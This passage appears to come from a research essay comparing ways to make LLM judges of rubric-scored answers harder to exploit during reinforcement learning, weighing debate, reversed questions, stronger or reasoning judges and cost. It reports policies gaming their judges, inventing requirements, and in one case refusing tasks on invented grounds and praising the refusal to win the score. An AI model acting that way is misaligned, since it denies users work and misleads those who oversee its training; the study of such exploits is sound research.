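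This supports letting the judge hear an opponent, but only weakly supports asking a question both ways. An opponent has a reason to point out that the warfarin answer names no dose. A reversed question can prompt the judge to look for the omission, but if the judge has already accepted "look out for anything unusual" as good enough, the question contains nothing to correct that.

These debates also put less pressure on the judge than training does. Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive mainly by choosing among several drafts, whereas a policy in training receives thousands of rewards for whatever works. Competition under that pressure can lead to invented requirements, as Liu and colleagues found. The judge in their experiments saw no rebuttal to either answer, so nobody pointed out that the user had not asked for these things.

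### Spending the money on a better judge

A developer who can afford a second call for every criterion could spend the money on a better judge instead. The best evidence for doing so comes from Mahmoud and colleagues, who found that the share of new credits that were wrong rose with GPT-4o-mini but not with gpt-oss-120b. Overall answer quality also fell less with the better judge. Strong models rated it from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric, and the medical policy's score fell by 2.26 points when trained against GPT-4o-mini and by 0.95 when trained against gpt-oss-120b. In science, the scores fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points.

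Switching to a stronger judge can add much more to the cost than asking a second question, however. Yang and colleagues paid at least 20 times as much per token for Claude Sonnet 4.6 as for GPT-4o-mini, so they used Sonnet only for occasional checks. For the price of one Sonnet verdict, a developer could ask GPT-4o-mini about 20 questions. But if GPT-4o-mini's errors mostly come from leniency, the extra questions would repeat many of the same mistakes.

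Using a larger judge does not always prevent exploitation. Liu and colleagues trained policies against judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters that gave scores without reasoning. The policies exploited all of them, though the larger ones took longer to exploit. Giving the largest judge a rubric written by the reference judge raised their agreement from 87.8 to 89.7 on a 100-point scale, but the policies still exploited the largest judge.

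Reasoning made more difference than size. A judge with 4 billion parameters that reasoned before scoring had slightly lower agreement, 85.9, yet the policies trained against it kept improving by the reference judge's standards. Much of that improvement was illusory. In the answers the researchers inspected from one policy, it refused the task on invented grounds and then praised its own refusal, and the reference judge accepted this. The policy fooled both the reference judge and GPT-4.1, although it was weaker than either. Both of those models are well behind the strongest current ones.

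A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is therefore a poor basis for choosing between these options. In another example, Zhang, Li and colleagues found that judges that gave their verdict before explaining it passed more unmet criteria, but training with them produced the best policies in 12 of 16 settings. The policies were small, and many of the differences were within the variation between runs. Still, a developer who chose the format with the fewest false accepts would often have chosen the worse one for training.

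A developer can combine the two options by sending a stronger judge only the answers on which a cheap judge contradicts itself, but training would probably make this less effective over time. As the policy learns to write answers that the cheap judge accepts under both wordings, contradictions become rarer, so the stronger judge sees fewer of the exploits and costs fall. To avoid mistaking the fall in contradictions for progress, the developer would also need to send the stronger judge a random sample of the answers on which the cheap judge's two replies agreed.
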